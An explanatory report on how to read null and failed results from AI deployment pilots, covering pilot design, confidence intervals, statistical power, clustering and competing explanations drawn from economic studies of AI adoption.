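# Reading null and failed results from AI deployment pilots

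## What a pilot is and what counts as a null or failed result

An AI deployment pilot is a limited, temporary use of an AI system in real work, run to help an organisation decide whether to use the system more widely. A hospital might let an assistant draft clinical notes on two wards for three months, or a council might give some of its caseworkers software that drafts letters. Some pilots lead straight to expansion. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported that the cancer centre would put an AI voice agent on the phone lines of its eight sites in North Carolina. During the pilot, the proportion of calls that went straight to triage nurses had fallen by nearly two-thirds. Many others show no effect, or end with the organisation switching the system off.

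Readers of a disappointing result tend to disagree about its cause. They may blame the technology, the organisation that used it, or the design of the test. They may also blame the age of the system, since a result from 2024 or 2025 does not describe the models on sale in late 2026. To settle this, they need to know what kind of exercise produced the result and exactly what was disappointing about it.

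### What separates a pilot from other kinds of test

Organisations use the word "pilot" loosely. In medicine, *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) describes researchers using "pilot study" both for work that prepares for a larger trial and for small, often opportunistic trials of whether a treatment works. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* reports that some studies are called pilots only because they were small or took place at one centre. Size is therefore a poor way to identify a pilot. An exercise is a pilot if the AI system does real work for a set period while the decision about wider use is still open.

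A demonstration usually doesn't involve real work. Its organisers choose the tasks and conditions, and the audience learns that the system can succeed at least once. The Cabinet Office's *Testing and Piloting Services* (2021), a guidance note for British government departments, describes a similar exercise called a "proof of concept", in which staff mock up a product and try it in a safe environment. Some demonstrations are also called pilots. For example, PIRU, a policy research unit in London, lists showing others how best to implement a policy among the purposes of piloting.

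In a benchmark test, researchers give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers. This measures the model's ability but leaves out the staff, records and customers on whom its usefulness depends. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for British government evaluators, covers the effects of AI systems in use and excludes benchmarks. It recommends considering experimental methods first.

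A full trial is large enough to settle whether a system helps. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) extended medicine's main reporting standard for randomised trials to pilots. It uses "definitive" only for trials that focus on effectiveness and have adequate statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real.

In a staged rollout, the organisation has already decided to adopt the system and introduces it at one site after another. In *Trying It Out*, a review of British government pilots, Jowell (2003) argued that a pilot is redundant when the policy is already fixed. Whether a staged introduction counts as a pilot depends on what the organisers would do if the results were bad. It can serve as one if they choose the order of sites at random, compare the early sites with those still waiting, and remain willing to stop.

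The label can also have legal consequences. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to list each use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. A 2025 OMB memorandum exempts pilots from the minimum risk practices for high-impact AI, which include testing before deployment and an impact assessment. To qualify, a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer must certify it, people must be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where it can. The exemption gives an agency some reason to keep calling a system a pilot after it has in effect decided to deploy it.

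### Checking that a system runs and measuring whether it helps

Jowell distinguished process pilots, which explore how to deliver a policy in practice, from impact pilots, which measure a policy's effects against a comparison group, and observed that many pilots are meant to do both.

A test of practicalities can be very useful even when it cannot measure the final outcome. *Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026), an annex to the British government's evaluation handbook, describes an example that did not involve AI. The Ministry of Justice wanted to extend prisoners' working week to 35 hours, and staff tried the longer hours for one week in one workshop at one prison. Lunch came earlier than planned, supervision was inconsistent, some prisoners struggled to attend healthcare or legal visits without missing work, and attendance dropped. Planning had not revealed these problems,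 and the team spent the next three months working on them. But a week in one workshop could not show whether longer hours reduce reoffending, one of the benefits that a government white paper had linked to purposeful activity in prison.

The features that help this kind of pilot find practical problems also make it a poor measure of benefit. Its organisers recruit only enough people to expose those problems. Twenty users will uncover a broken login, but they are too few to reveal a 5% saving in time. There is often no comparison group, because the organisers don't need one to find such problems. They also keep changing the arrangements as they learn, so by the end there may be no single version whose effect anyone could measure. Voisey and colleagues warn that teams can lose sight of which version produced the results.

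Eldridge and colleagues, in the CONSORT extension, advise against formal tests of effectiveness in a pilot trial, because measuring effectiveness is not the pilot's purpose and it will usually lack the power to do so. They want the number of participants to be based on the feasibility questions, and the design to include a way of deciding what happens next. This may involve progression criteria, which are thresholds the organisers set before the pilot for expanding, changing or stopping.

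Their advice concerns randomised pilots that come before a definitive trial, though they think many of the principles might apply more widely. That condition matters for AI because a council or hospital buying software may not plan a later trial. The Cabinet Office expects departments to move directly from a successful pilot to full implementation. It also tells them not to use a pilot to justify a business case, because other tests, such as an earlier policy trial with a control, suit that purpose better. So medical researchers measure benefit after the pilot, while the Cabinet Office would have departments measure it before. An organisation that runs only a feasibility pilot does neither, so if its report records "no demonstrated benefit", the most likely explanation is that it never tried to measure benefit.

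### A measured difference and its uncertainty

Suppose a council employs 100 caseworkers who answer letters, and it wants to know whether an AI drafting assistant saves them time. It randomly chooses 50 of them to use the assistant for eight weeks. The other 50 work as before and form the control group. Because they are comparable to the first 50, their results show what would have happened without the assistant.

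Drawing lots is randomisation, which helps separate the software's effect from other causes. If the council had asked for volunteers, its quickest staff might have come forward, and a gap between the groups could have come from the people rather than the software. If it had compared the same staff before and after they got the software, a run of simple letters in the later weeks would have looked like a benefit.

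At the end of the pilot, caseworkers with the assistant average 38 minutes per letter, and the control group averages 40. The effect size is the difference, which is 2 minutes less per letter, or 5%. Suppose the caseworkers' individual averages have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 10 minutes. A different random assignment could have put slightly faster or slower people in each group, making the difference larger or smaller. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary between random assignments. With 50 people in each group, it is the square root of (10²/50 + 10²/50), which is 2 minutes.

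The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 2 minutes lost to 6 minutes saved. Effects in this range are reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% means that intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 studies out of 100. The interval accounts only for chance, so a badly chosen outcome or a faulty timer would not widen it.

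Statistical significance is a cruder summary of the same information. The p-value, about 0.32 here, is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the assistant had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which in a comparison like this one happens when the 95% interval excludes zero. The council's interval includes zero, so its result is null, meaning that researchers can't distinguish the measured difference from zero.

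### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of no effect

The pilot has left open whether the council's assistant works. Suppose that the licence pays for itself if the assistant saves 4 minutes per letter. Then 4 minutes is the smallest effect that matters, meaning the smallest benefit or harm that would change the decision. The interval includes both a saving of 4 minutes and a loss of 2 minutes, so the council's managers can't conclude from these data that the assistant does not work.

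Now suppose a group of councils runs the same comparison with 2,500 caseworkers, half of them with the assistant, and finds a saving of half a minute. The standard error shrinks to 0.4 minutes, and the interval runs from 0.3 minutes lost to 1.3 minutes saved. This is also a null result, but a saving of 4 minutes is now far outside the interval, so the managers can fairly conclude that the assistant, as their staff used it, does not save enough time to justify its price. Comparing p-values would not reveal that the large study is the one that counts against buying, since its p-value, about 0.21, is lower than the small study's.

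Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, made this distinction for medical readers and objected to calling a trial "negative" when it had shown only an absence of evidence of a difference. They cited a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, which enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. With so few patients, it had a 5% chance of a significant result even if a worthwhile difference existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

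Such mistakes can add up across a field. Altman and Bland also described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five reached statistical significance, but an overview of all 24 found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. The inconclusive trials had delayed recognition of a treatment that saved lives. A series of small AI pilots with null results could hide a modest benefit in the same way, if the pilots tested much the same system on much the same work.

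Experienced researchers still get this wrong. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) read the abstracts of 50 randomised trials with non-significant main results in four leading medical journals. Of these, 28 concluded that the treatments did not differ, and only one clearly said that the finding was inconclusive. In one of the trials, 230 patients had either a procedure to widen narrowed heart arteries or a placebo. Exercise time differed by 16.6 seconds in favour of the procedure, with an interval from 8.9 seconds in favour of the placebo to 42 seconds in favour of the procedure. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 30 seconds, which is inside that interval, yet the abstract stated that the procedure did no better than placebo. Hemming and colleagues looked only at abstracts, where space is short, but these journals have demanding editors, which an organisation's own pilot report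 seldom has.

An ordinary p-value can count against the assumption of no effect but never in its favour, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, so showing that an effect is absent requires a method designed for that purpose. One such method is the equivalence test, in which the analyst fixes a margin, such as 4 minutes in either direction, and tests whether the data are incompatible with an effect at least that large. The study of 2,500 caseworkers would pass because its whole interval sits well within the margin, but the study of 100 would not.

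The council still does not have to buy the assistant. Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable not to accept a new treatment without evidence in its favour, and a manager can likewise turn down the assistant because its benefit remains unproven.

### Five disappointing outcomes

A headline about a failed AI pilot may refer to any of the following, and only the fourth example is real.

- The difference is near zero and the measurement is precise. Among the 2,500 caseworkers, the assistant saves at most about 1.3 minutes per letter, when buyers need 4.
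- The difference is too uncertain to call. Among the 100 caseworkers, the assistant may cost 2 minutes per letter or save 6.
- The pilot measures a harm. Caseworkers with the assistant take 5 minutes longer per letter, with an interval from 1 to 9 minutes longer.
- The system misses a technical standard. Nebraska Medicine, an American health system, shelved a cancer registry tool whose accuracy topped out near 80%, as Bruce (2026), in *The pilot we killed*, reported.
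- The organisation abandons the pilot before it produces data. The supplier withdraws the product in the second week, before anyone has timed a letter.

A precise difference near zero and an uncertain difference are both null results, but they should lead to different decisions. A measured harm is not a null result, because its interval excludes zero. It makes the pilot a failed one, meaning that the organisation stops or rejects it because the system missed a required standard, caused harm or went unused. Harm may not show up in an average, but a single letter that discloses a tenant's medical history to a neighbour may be reason enough to stop the pilot.

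An organisation doesn't need a control group to see whether a system missed a required standard, because it compares the system with a threshold, but chance can still affect the result. If a tool gets 80 records right out of 100 and the requirement is 85%, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, and the shortfall may be due to which records the staff happened to check. If it gets 800 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 77% to 82%, and chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

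Abandoned pilots are the hardest to classify. If staff stopped using the software, the pilot failed, and that is a finding about the system in that workplace. If the budget ran out or the manager behind the project left, the pilot is unfinished, and counting it as a failure of the technology would be a mistake. Partial data also need care. Jowell warned that early results can mislead, and that a timetable too short for a policy to become established can create a false impression of failure. Jowell also urged governments to regard a pilot that exposes a flawed policy as a success, because it may have averted a larger embarrassment. An organisation can likewise regard a pilot as a success if it measures a harm, misses a standard or finds a precisely estimated zero effect. A pilot that stops without data uses money and staff time without informing the decision.

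## Four ways to read a disappointing pilot

People can accept the same figures from a pilot and draw different lessons. Suppose a council's drafting assistant has saved caseworkers little or no time. One manager concludes that the software isn't much use. Another blames the council for giving staff a login and changing nothing else about their work. The analyst thinks the pilot was too small to show a benefit, and the supplier points out that a newer model has since replaced the one the council tried.

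Any of the four explanations could be right. Economists have studied them all, mostly with data on whole firms or labour markets, so their work shows how plausible each one is in general. Managers need evidence from their own pilot to choose between them.

### The technology delivers little

People who hold this view argue that if chatbots made office workers much more productive, the effect should by now appear in pay, hours or employment, at least among the heaviest users.

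In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such traces in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations whose tasks chatbots can speed up, including software developers, accountants, journalists, teachers and office clerks. They invited 115,000 people to each of two rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024, and 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the second. ChatGPT was the dominant chatbot throughout. With Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, they linked each person's answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

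Humlum and Vestergaard then compared the change in users' pay with the change in similar non-users' pay, a method known as difference-in-differences. Comparing pay levels alone would have been misleading. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users without encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After allowing for these gaps, they found average effects on earnings, hours and wages close to zero, with confidence intervals that excluded effects larger than 2% two years after the release. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have moved in parallel without chatbots. Users' pay was in fact growing slightly faster beforehand, and the main estimates allow for that too.

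The result held for people who used chatbots daily and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. It also held at workplaces that combined encouragement, an enterprise chatbot and training, where 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work. The study could detect changes, since it found that by December 2024 users had switched occupations more often than non-users and were working more in their latest occupation, by about 4% of a full-time job.

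Executives give a similar account. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% used some form of AI, and the large majority reported no material effect on employment or productivity.

The weakness of the Danish evidence is that pay and hours are only indirect measures of output. Official data on firms' revenue ended in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard could not test whether users produced more. In the 2025 version of the paper, they estimated that average time savings were 3% and that 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. At those rates, a 3% productivity gain would raise pay by about 0.2% at most. Even a 25% gain would raise it by less than 2%, which the study could not have distinguished from zero.

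Pay can stay the same while work changes, for several reasons. Some 85% of users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks. Chatbots also created entirely new tasks for about 8% of users without employer support and roughly 17% of those with it. Over a third of the new tasks involved checking AI output or complying with rules about it, and some teachers who had never used a chatbot were now trying to detect homework written by one. An employer who never endorsed the tool may see no reason to pay more for using it, and workers may value easier work enough to accept the same wage. Workers may also overestimate the time they save. Rigid pay scales are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because software developers and marketers, who negotiate individually, showed the same result as teachers, who don't.

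These changes in tasks help to explain the paper's new title, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) had called it *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, and ended the abstract by challenging "narratives of imminent labor market transformation". The 2026 abstract, which draws on the same surveys, ends with the claim that technology reshapes work well before it affects earnings or hours. A footnote gives the old title but no reason for the change. They probably came to see the reorganisation of tasks as the main finding and the lack of change in earnings as an early phase. In RFBerlin's summary of the paper, Humlum warned that headline figures on jobs and wages "will miss the transformation already underway".

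Later Danish data complicate the sceptics' case further. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's existing employment trend and measured how far the firm departed from it. Compared with non-adopters, adopters' employment had fallen about 6% behind after two years and 11% by late 2025. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and it reflected reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Wages did not respond.

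This appears to conflict with Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no change in total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The two teams defined adoption differently and sampled different employers, and the bank's data ran a year longer. Bonin and colleagues also don't claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may adopt AI and hire less as part of the same strategy.

A sceptic can still reply that lower hiring is not the same as higher productivity, and that about half the Danish adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. The sceptic might add that if a time saving shows up in neither the payroll nor the accounts, a buyer will find it hard to tell from no saving.

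### The organisation failed, not the AI

Executives tend to blame planning. *Getting past the pilot* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports on a discussion among business leaders about AI projects that do well in testing and then stall. Sean Bruich, chief technology officer of the drug company Amgen, wanted companies to try many ideas but be strict about which pilots they approve. Lashonda Anderson-Williams of the software company Salesforce said that many firms lack a proper record of their workflow, so an AI agent has nothing to follow. Caitlin Halferty of Thomson Reuters recommended finding out early which data a project needs and involving privacy and security staff if the data are sensitive. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Trap Behind AI Experimentation* was prompted by the MIT NANDA report's finding that 95% of generative AI investments had produced no measurable return. It likewise attributes the problem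 to a lack of discipline in applying AI, not to the technology's potential.

These accounts describe specific faults that a manager could look for, but they come from people with a stake in the answer. Salesforce sells AI agents, and an executive who blames poor preparation implies that better management, which executives provide, will solve the problem.

Economists have a more developed version, the productivity J-curve. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models what happens when firms adopt a general purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing. To benefit, firms must also redesign processes, retrain people and develop new products. National accounts mostly miss these investments.

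Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year. In the first year, 10 of them stop making units and redesign the work around a new system. Measured productivity falls 10%, to 90 units from 100 people, because the accounts leave out the value of the redesign. Three years later the 100 people make 115 units, and the accounts now overstate productivity because they don't count the earlier redesign as an input. Over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in a J shape. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software, the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

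In that model much of the dip is a measurement error. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found real losses in factories in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, which used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of AI use were 1.33% less productive, after adjusting for size, equipment, management and other technology. A second method, which isolated plants whose AI use depended on whether they had people with AI expertise, gave a loss of about 44%, though the researchers do not treat that figure as typical. Plants using AI also accumulated half-finished goods and shed workers, which are signs of disruption that an accounting error would not produce. At older plants, about half the loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well.

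Early adopters that survived the dip later grew faster. The firms that did not survive are missing from the rising part of the curve, which matters to a manager deciding whether to wait. McElheran and colleagues also could not see when the gains overtook the losses, and their data predate generative AI.

Two newer studies examine systems closer to those that organisations now pilot. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Firms that were told how other companies had reorganised production around AI found 44% more uses for it, mostly in product development and strategy. This suggests that not knowing where to apply AI had been holding firms back. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyses software work at 718 companies and finds that AI agents sped up coding, but the gain did not fully reach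 the firms' output because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A manager could read this as a failure to staff the review stage, but a sceptic could answer that more revisions mean the agents' code was worse.

#### When blaming the organisation becomes an excuse

The problem with this explanation is that it can fit any result, since a success can be attributed to the organisation adapting well and a failure to its not having adapted yet. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argued that productivity data would not show the AI boom until companies stopped cutting costs and started building. In any year when the data stay flat, a defender of AI could say that companies have not yet built enough.

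Some researchers stretch the J-curve in the same way. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) says the return on AI is "there, but delayed", and allows up to 30 years for major technologies. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, dates adoption from a bank's first mention of generative AI in its regulatory filings. Banks' relative performance declined before that date and jumped in the quarter of adoption. The paper treats this as a J-curve, arguing that banks were spending on preparation beforehand. But the theory predicts a dip after adoption, and if a dip before adoption also counts, almost any pattern would fit. It is at least as likely that banks choose a good quarter to announce their AI plans.

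The explanation can be tested only if its supporters say in advance what is missing and when the benefit should arrive. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* gives a timetable, with costs in the first 12 to 18 months and value emerging between 24 and 42 months. If no gain had appeared after 42 months, that would count against the explanation, whereas a buyer could never check a lag of 30 years.

A council can test the claim by varying the organisation as well as the software. Suppose it splits its caseworkers at random into four groups. One group works as before and averages 40 minutes a letter. The second gets the assistant and averages 39. The third gets a simpler approval procedure but no assistant, and averages 36. The fourth gets both, and averages 31. The assistant saves 1 minute under the old procedure and 5 under the new one, so the old procedure was limiting the time it saved. If the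 fourth group had averaged 35, the assistant would have saved 1 minute either way. The new procedure would still have been worth adopting, but the claim that it would make the assistant more useful would have been wrong. Without the third group, the council would probably have credited the software with the whole improvement. The design needs many more people than a simple comparison, because it measures a difference between two differences.

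An easier check is to look at the best-prepared sites. Humlum and Vestergaard did something similar, and found no effect on pay even in workplaces that encouraged AI use and provided enterprise tools and training. Their test is partial, because training staff is not the same as redesigning their work, and pay may not change with output. If sites with good data, trained staff and revised procedures do no better on a direct measure such as time per letter, and the estimate is precise, poor preparation is unlikely to explain the disappointing result.

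### The test could not have shown an effect

Under this explanation, the assistant may or may not work, and the pilot would probably have produced the same result either way. The council's comparison of 100 caseworkers fits this explanation because its interval included both no saving and a worthwhile one.

Poor data can hide an effect in a large study too. Bonin and colleagues found their employment gap in monthly payroll records. When they repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual balance sheets, the confidence bands ran from roughly −8% to +5%. That range contains every effect in the paper, so the annual data alone would have produced a null result.

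A pilot may also be too short to show an effect. The gap in the Danish data widened at a roughly steady rate and reached 6% after two years. At that rate it would have been under 1% after three months, the length of many pilots.

Workers in the control group may also be using chatbots on their own. In Denmark, 41% of workers whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work. Suppose a pilot's control group used chatbots at that rate, 93% of the pilot group used them, and each user saved 4 minutes a letter. The measured difference would be about 2 minutes, because chatbot use differs between the groups by only 52 percentage points. Bonin and colleagues planned around this problem by starting from firms that adopted in 2023, because they judged that by 2025 the remaining non-users were no longer a credible comparison group.

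Managers who are fond of a project can abuse this explanation, since any study could have been larger or longer. Asking which effects the pilot's results rule out helps guard against that. If the supplier had promised to cut the time per letter by 30%, or 12 minutes, then even the council's small pilot contradicts the promise, because the largest saving in its interval was 6 minutes. A saving of 4 minutes remains possible, but someone who promised 12 minutes before the pilot and says afterwards that 4 would have been enough has changed the claim to fit the result.

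### The system has since been replaced

Software development offers the best evidence that pilot results go out of date, because developers have been through several generations of tools and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, to avoid having undetected AI users in the control group. The main measure was commits, the bundles of changes that developers save to a project. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by about 40%. The total effect rose to about 140% with agents that edit code alongside the developer, and to 180% with agents that work alone on a task.

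A company that tried autocomplete in 2022 and saw little benefit would have learned almost nothing about the agents of 2026. METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%, also tested tools that newer ones have since surpassed. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches, as one would expect if better models, and not just practice, were driving the gains.

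But the gains were smaller at each later stage. Commits rose 180%, the number of projects developers worked on rose 50%, and releases, meaning finished versions of the software, rose 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the human work still needed to review and release code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a poor replacement for human work at the later stages.

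To see how tight that limit is, let C be the amount of code and H the human effort on review and release. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³) raised to the power −⅓. If C and H both start at 1, output is 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output to about 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to about 1.26. A new model that only writes more code would therefore barely improve on the old pilot's result, while one that also took over part of the review could change it a great deal.

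Suppliers can always blame a failed pilot on an old system, because there is always a newer model. A buyer can test that argument by finding out why the old system failed and whether the new one fixes the problem. Nebraska Medicine's cancer registry tool fell short on accuracy, so a hospital in that position could run the current version on the same records and count the errors. If staff abandoned a tool because it needed a separate login, they would probably not use a better model behind the same login either.

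A result that improves over time is harder to interpret, because organisations adapt while models improve. The employment gap in Denmark grew from 6% to 11% as firms gained experience with AI, but they were also using better models by late 2025. Recent adopters could help separate the two causes. If they gain as much in their first months with a current model as experienced firms do, the improvement came mostly from the model. If they start with a dip, reorganisation still takes time.

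### Telling the readings apart

Most disagreements about a disappointing pilot come down to four questions.

| Reading | Question to ask | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The technology delivers little | Does the current version help where conditions are good? | A precise estimate that excludes the smallest effect that matters, from well-prepared sites |
| The organisation failed | Does the same system do better when the work around it changes? | A fault that someone can point to, and a larger effect where managers fixed it |
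| The test could not have shown an effect | Would this pilot have detected the smallest effect that matters? | A wide interval, a control group with its own chatbots, or an outcome far removed from the task |
| The system has since been replaced | Does the new version succeed where the old one failed? | Better results on the same cases, with the same staff and procedures |

It makes sense to check the quality of the test first, because a pilot that could not detect a worthwhile effect provides little evidence about the technology's average benefit or how well the organisation used it. The pilot may still have exposed practical faults.

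One pilot can support several readings. Suppose the council ran its comparison of 100 caseworkers in spring 2025. The test was too weak to show whether the assistant saved enough time. Managers had to approve every letter by hand, and the approval queue grew during the pilot, so the council's procedures probably reduced the benefit. The supplier changed the model in early 2026, so the result also applies to an old system. The sceptic could still be right, since a true saving of zero would fit the same data.

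The council could give the new version 200 of the old letters and have caseworkers judge the drafts without knowing which version wrote them. This would take a few days' work. If the drafts were no better, the supplier's argument would be much weaker. If they were clearly better, the council would have a reason to run a larger pilot, but it would need to fix the approval queue first, because otherwise faster drafting would only make the queue longer.

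## Whether the pilot was large enough to detect an effect

The council that gave a drafting assistant to 50 of its 100 caseworkers needed it to save 4 minutes a letter to cover the licence. If the assistant really did save 4 minutes, the pilot would still have had only a 52% chance of producing a significant result. The council could have calculated this chance, known as statistical power, before the pilot began, using the number of participants, how much their results usually varied and the smallest effect that would still matter.

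### How many people a pilot needs

Researchers call a difference significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true effect, so if the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all pilots would fail to produce a significant difference. For 80% of pilots to produce one, which is the usual target, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84).

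With two equal groups of n people, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (2 × variance ÷ n), where the variance is the standard deviation squared. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a rule of thumb:

n in each group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ (effect squared)

The exact multiplier is 15.7, and for 90% power it is about 21. The council's caseworkers had a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so detecting a saving of 4 minutes requires 16 × 100 ÷ 16, or 100 people in each group. The council had only 50 in each group, so it could reliably detect only savings of about 5.6 minutes or more.

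In an example office, staff process an average of 100 insurance claims each a month, with a standard deviation of 30, which is a modest spread for people who do the same job. If 50 staff get an AI tool and 50 don't, the smallest gain the office can reliably detect is about 17%. The table shows how many people it would need to detect smaller gains. The last column assumes the office has earlier output figures for each person, which cut the unexplained variation by 64%.

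| True gain in output | People needed in each group | With earlier output figures |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 50 | 18 |
| 10% | 144 | 52 |
| 5% | 576 | 207 |
| 3% | 1,600 | 576 |
| 1% | 14,400 | 5,184 |
| 0.5% | 57,600 | 20,736 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, because the rule divides by the square of the effect. A 3% gain is a reasonable assumption, since it matches the average time saving that Humlum and Vestergaard estimated for Danish chatbot users. With 50 people in each group, the office would have about an 8% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

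Low power also distorts significant results. The office's standard error is 6% of output, so a measured difference must be about 12% or more to be significant. If the true gain is 3%, every significant gain will be at least about four times too large, and about one significant result in 11 will wrongly show a loss. Managers should therefore be cautious about large gains from small pilots as well as null results.

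### When the break-even gain is too small to measure

Many AI tools cost little compared with the salaries of the people who use them. Suppose the office pays each person £40,000 a year and a year's licence costs £200, or 0.5% of salary. If a person's work is worth at least their salary, the tool pays for itself with a 0.5% gain in output, about 11 minutes in a 37.5-hour week. To detect that gain, the office would need 57,600 people in each group, and few employers have that many people doing the same job.

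About 87 times out of 100, a pilot with 50 people in each group would miss even a 5% gain, which would be worth ten times the price of the licence. It would be just as likely to miss a 5% loss. The null result is therefore not a good reason for the office to cancel the tool or to assume that it is harmless.

Economists have had the same problem in advertising. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish a campaign that lost half its money from one that made a 50% profit. An advertisement costs so little per person that a tiny increase in sales pays for it, but an increase that small is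 hard to detect because purchases vary enormously from person to person. Claims processing varies much less than shopping, but an office pilot has perhaps 100 people instead of a million.

A pilot can detect an effect with fewer people if it measures the task the tool helps with instead of total output. If the assistant makes writing letters 10% faster and letters take up 30% of the week, total output rises by about 3%. The council would need about 100 people in each group to detect the 10% saving on letters, while the claims office would need 1,600 to detect a 3% gain in output. The drawback is that the time saved on letters is only useful if the caseworker does something worthwhile with it.

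Another is to remove variation that has nothing to do with the tool. Some staff are always faster than others, and an analyst who knows how fast each person was before the pilot can adjust for this. If earlier output has correlation r with output during the pilot, the adjustment multiplies the variance by about 1 − r². The table's last column assumes r = 0.8, which leaves 36% of the variance. The true r may be lower, especially if the mix of work changes from month to month, so the office should estimate it from old records before relying on the adjustment.

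A crossover design goes further by having each person work under both conditions in random order. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) used this design at Duke to compare two AI tools that write clinical notes, and found that clinicians saved more time with one than the other. The design works well for comparing similar products but less well for comparing a tool with no AI, because people may keep some of the working habits they learned with the tool after they stop using it.

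### People who work together are not independent

The rule of thumb assumes that each person's result is independent. But people in the same team share a manager, a caseload and habits, so their results tend to be similar. This is called clustering, and it matters most when an organisation randomises whole teams, which it may do to stop users from passing tips or the tool's output to colleagues in the control group.

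Statisticians measure the likeness with the intracluster correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters rather than within them. If each cluster has m people, the pilot needs more people by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the claims office assigns ten teams of ten people, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so the 100 staff give about as much information as 53 independent people. The smallest gain the office can reliably detect rises from 17% to about 23%. The formula leaves out some uncertainty that comes from having only five teams on each side.

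Adding teams helps a pilot detect an effect much more than making the teams bigger. At a ρ of 0.1, a team can never count for more than ten independent people (1 ÷ ρ), even if it has 500 members.

The formula also applies when one person produces many pieces of work. A council might report that its pilot covered 20,000 letters, but if 100 caseworkers wrote 200 each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 20.9 and the letters are equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent ones. Pilots often look larger than they are because they report the number of letters, calls or visits.

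Ignoring clustering makes the confidence interval too narrow. If the claims office analysed its ten teams as 100 independent people, it would find a significant effect about 15% of the time when the tool had no effect, instead of 5%. So if a pilot randomised teams and its report gives a p-value without mentioning teams in the analysis, the report probably overstates how certain the result is.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

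To show that any benefit is too small to pay for the tool, an organisation needs an equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests. With the council's margin of 4 minutes, one tests whether any saving is smaller than 4 minutes and the other whether any loss is smaller than 4 minutes. If both pass at the 5% level, the analyst can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. The quickest way to run both tests is to check whether the 90% confidence interval falls entirely within the margin. Analysts use 90% because each test puts its 5% error in only one direction.

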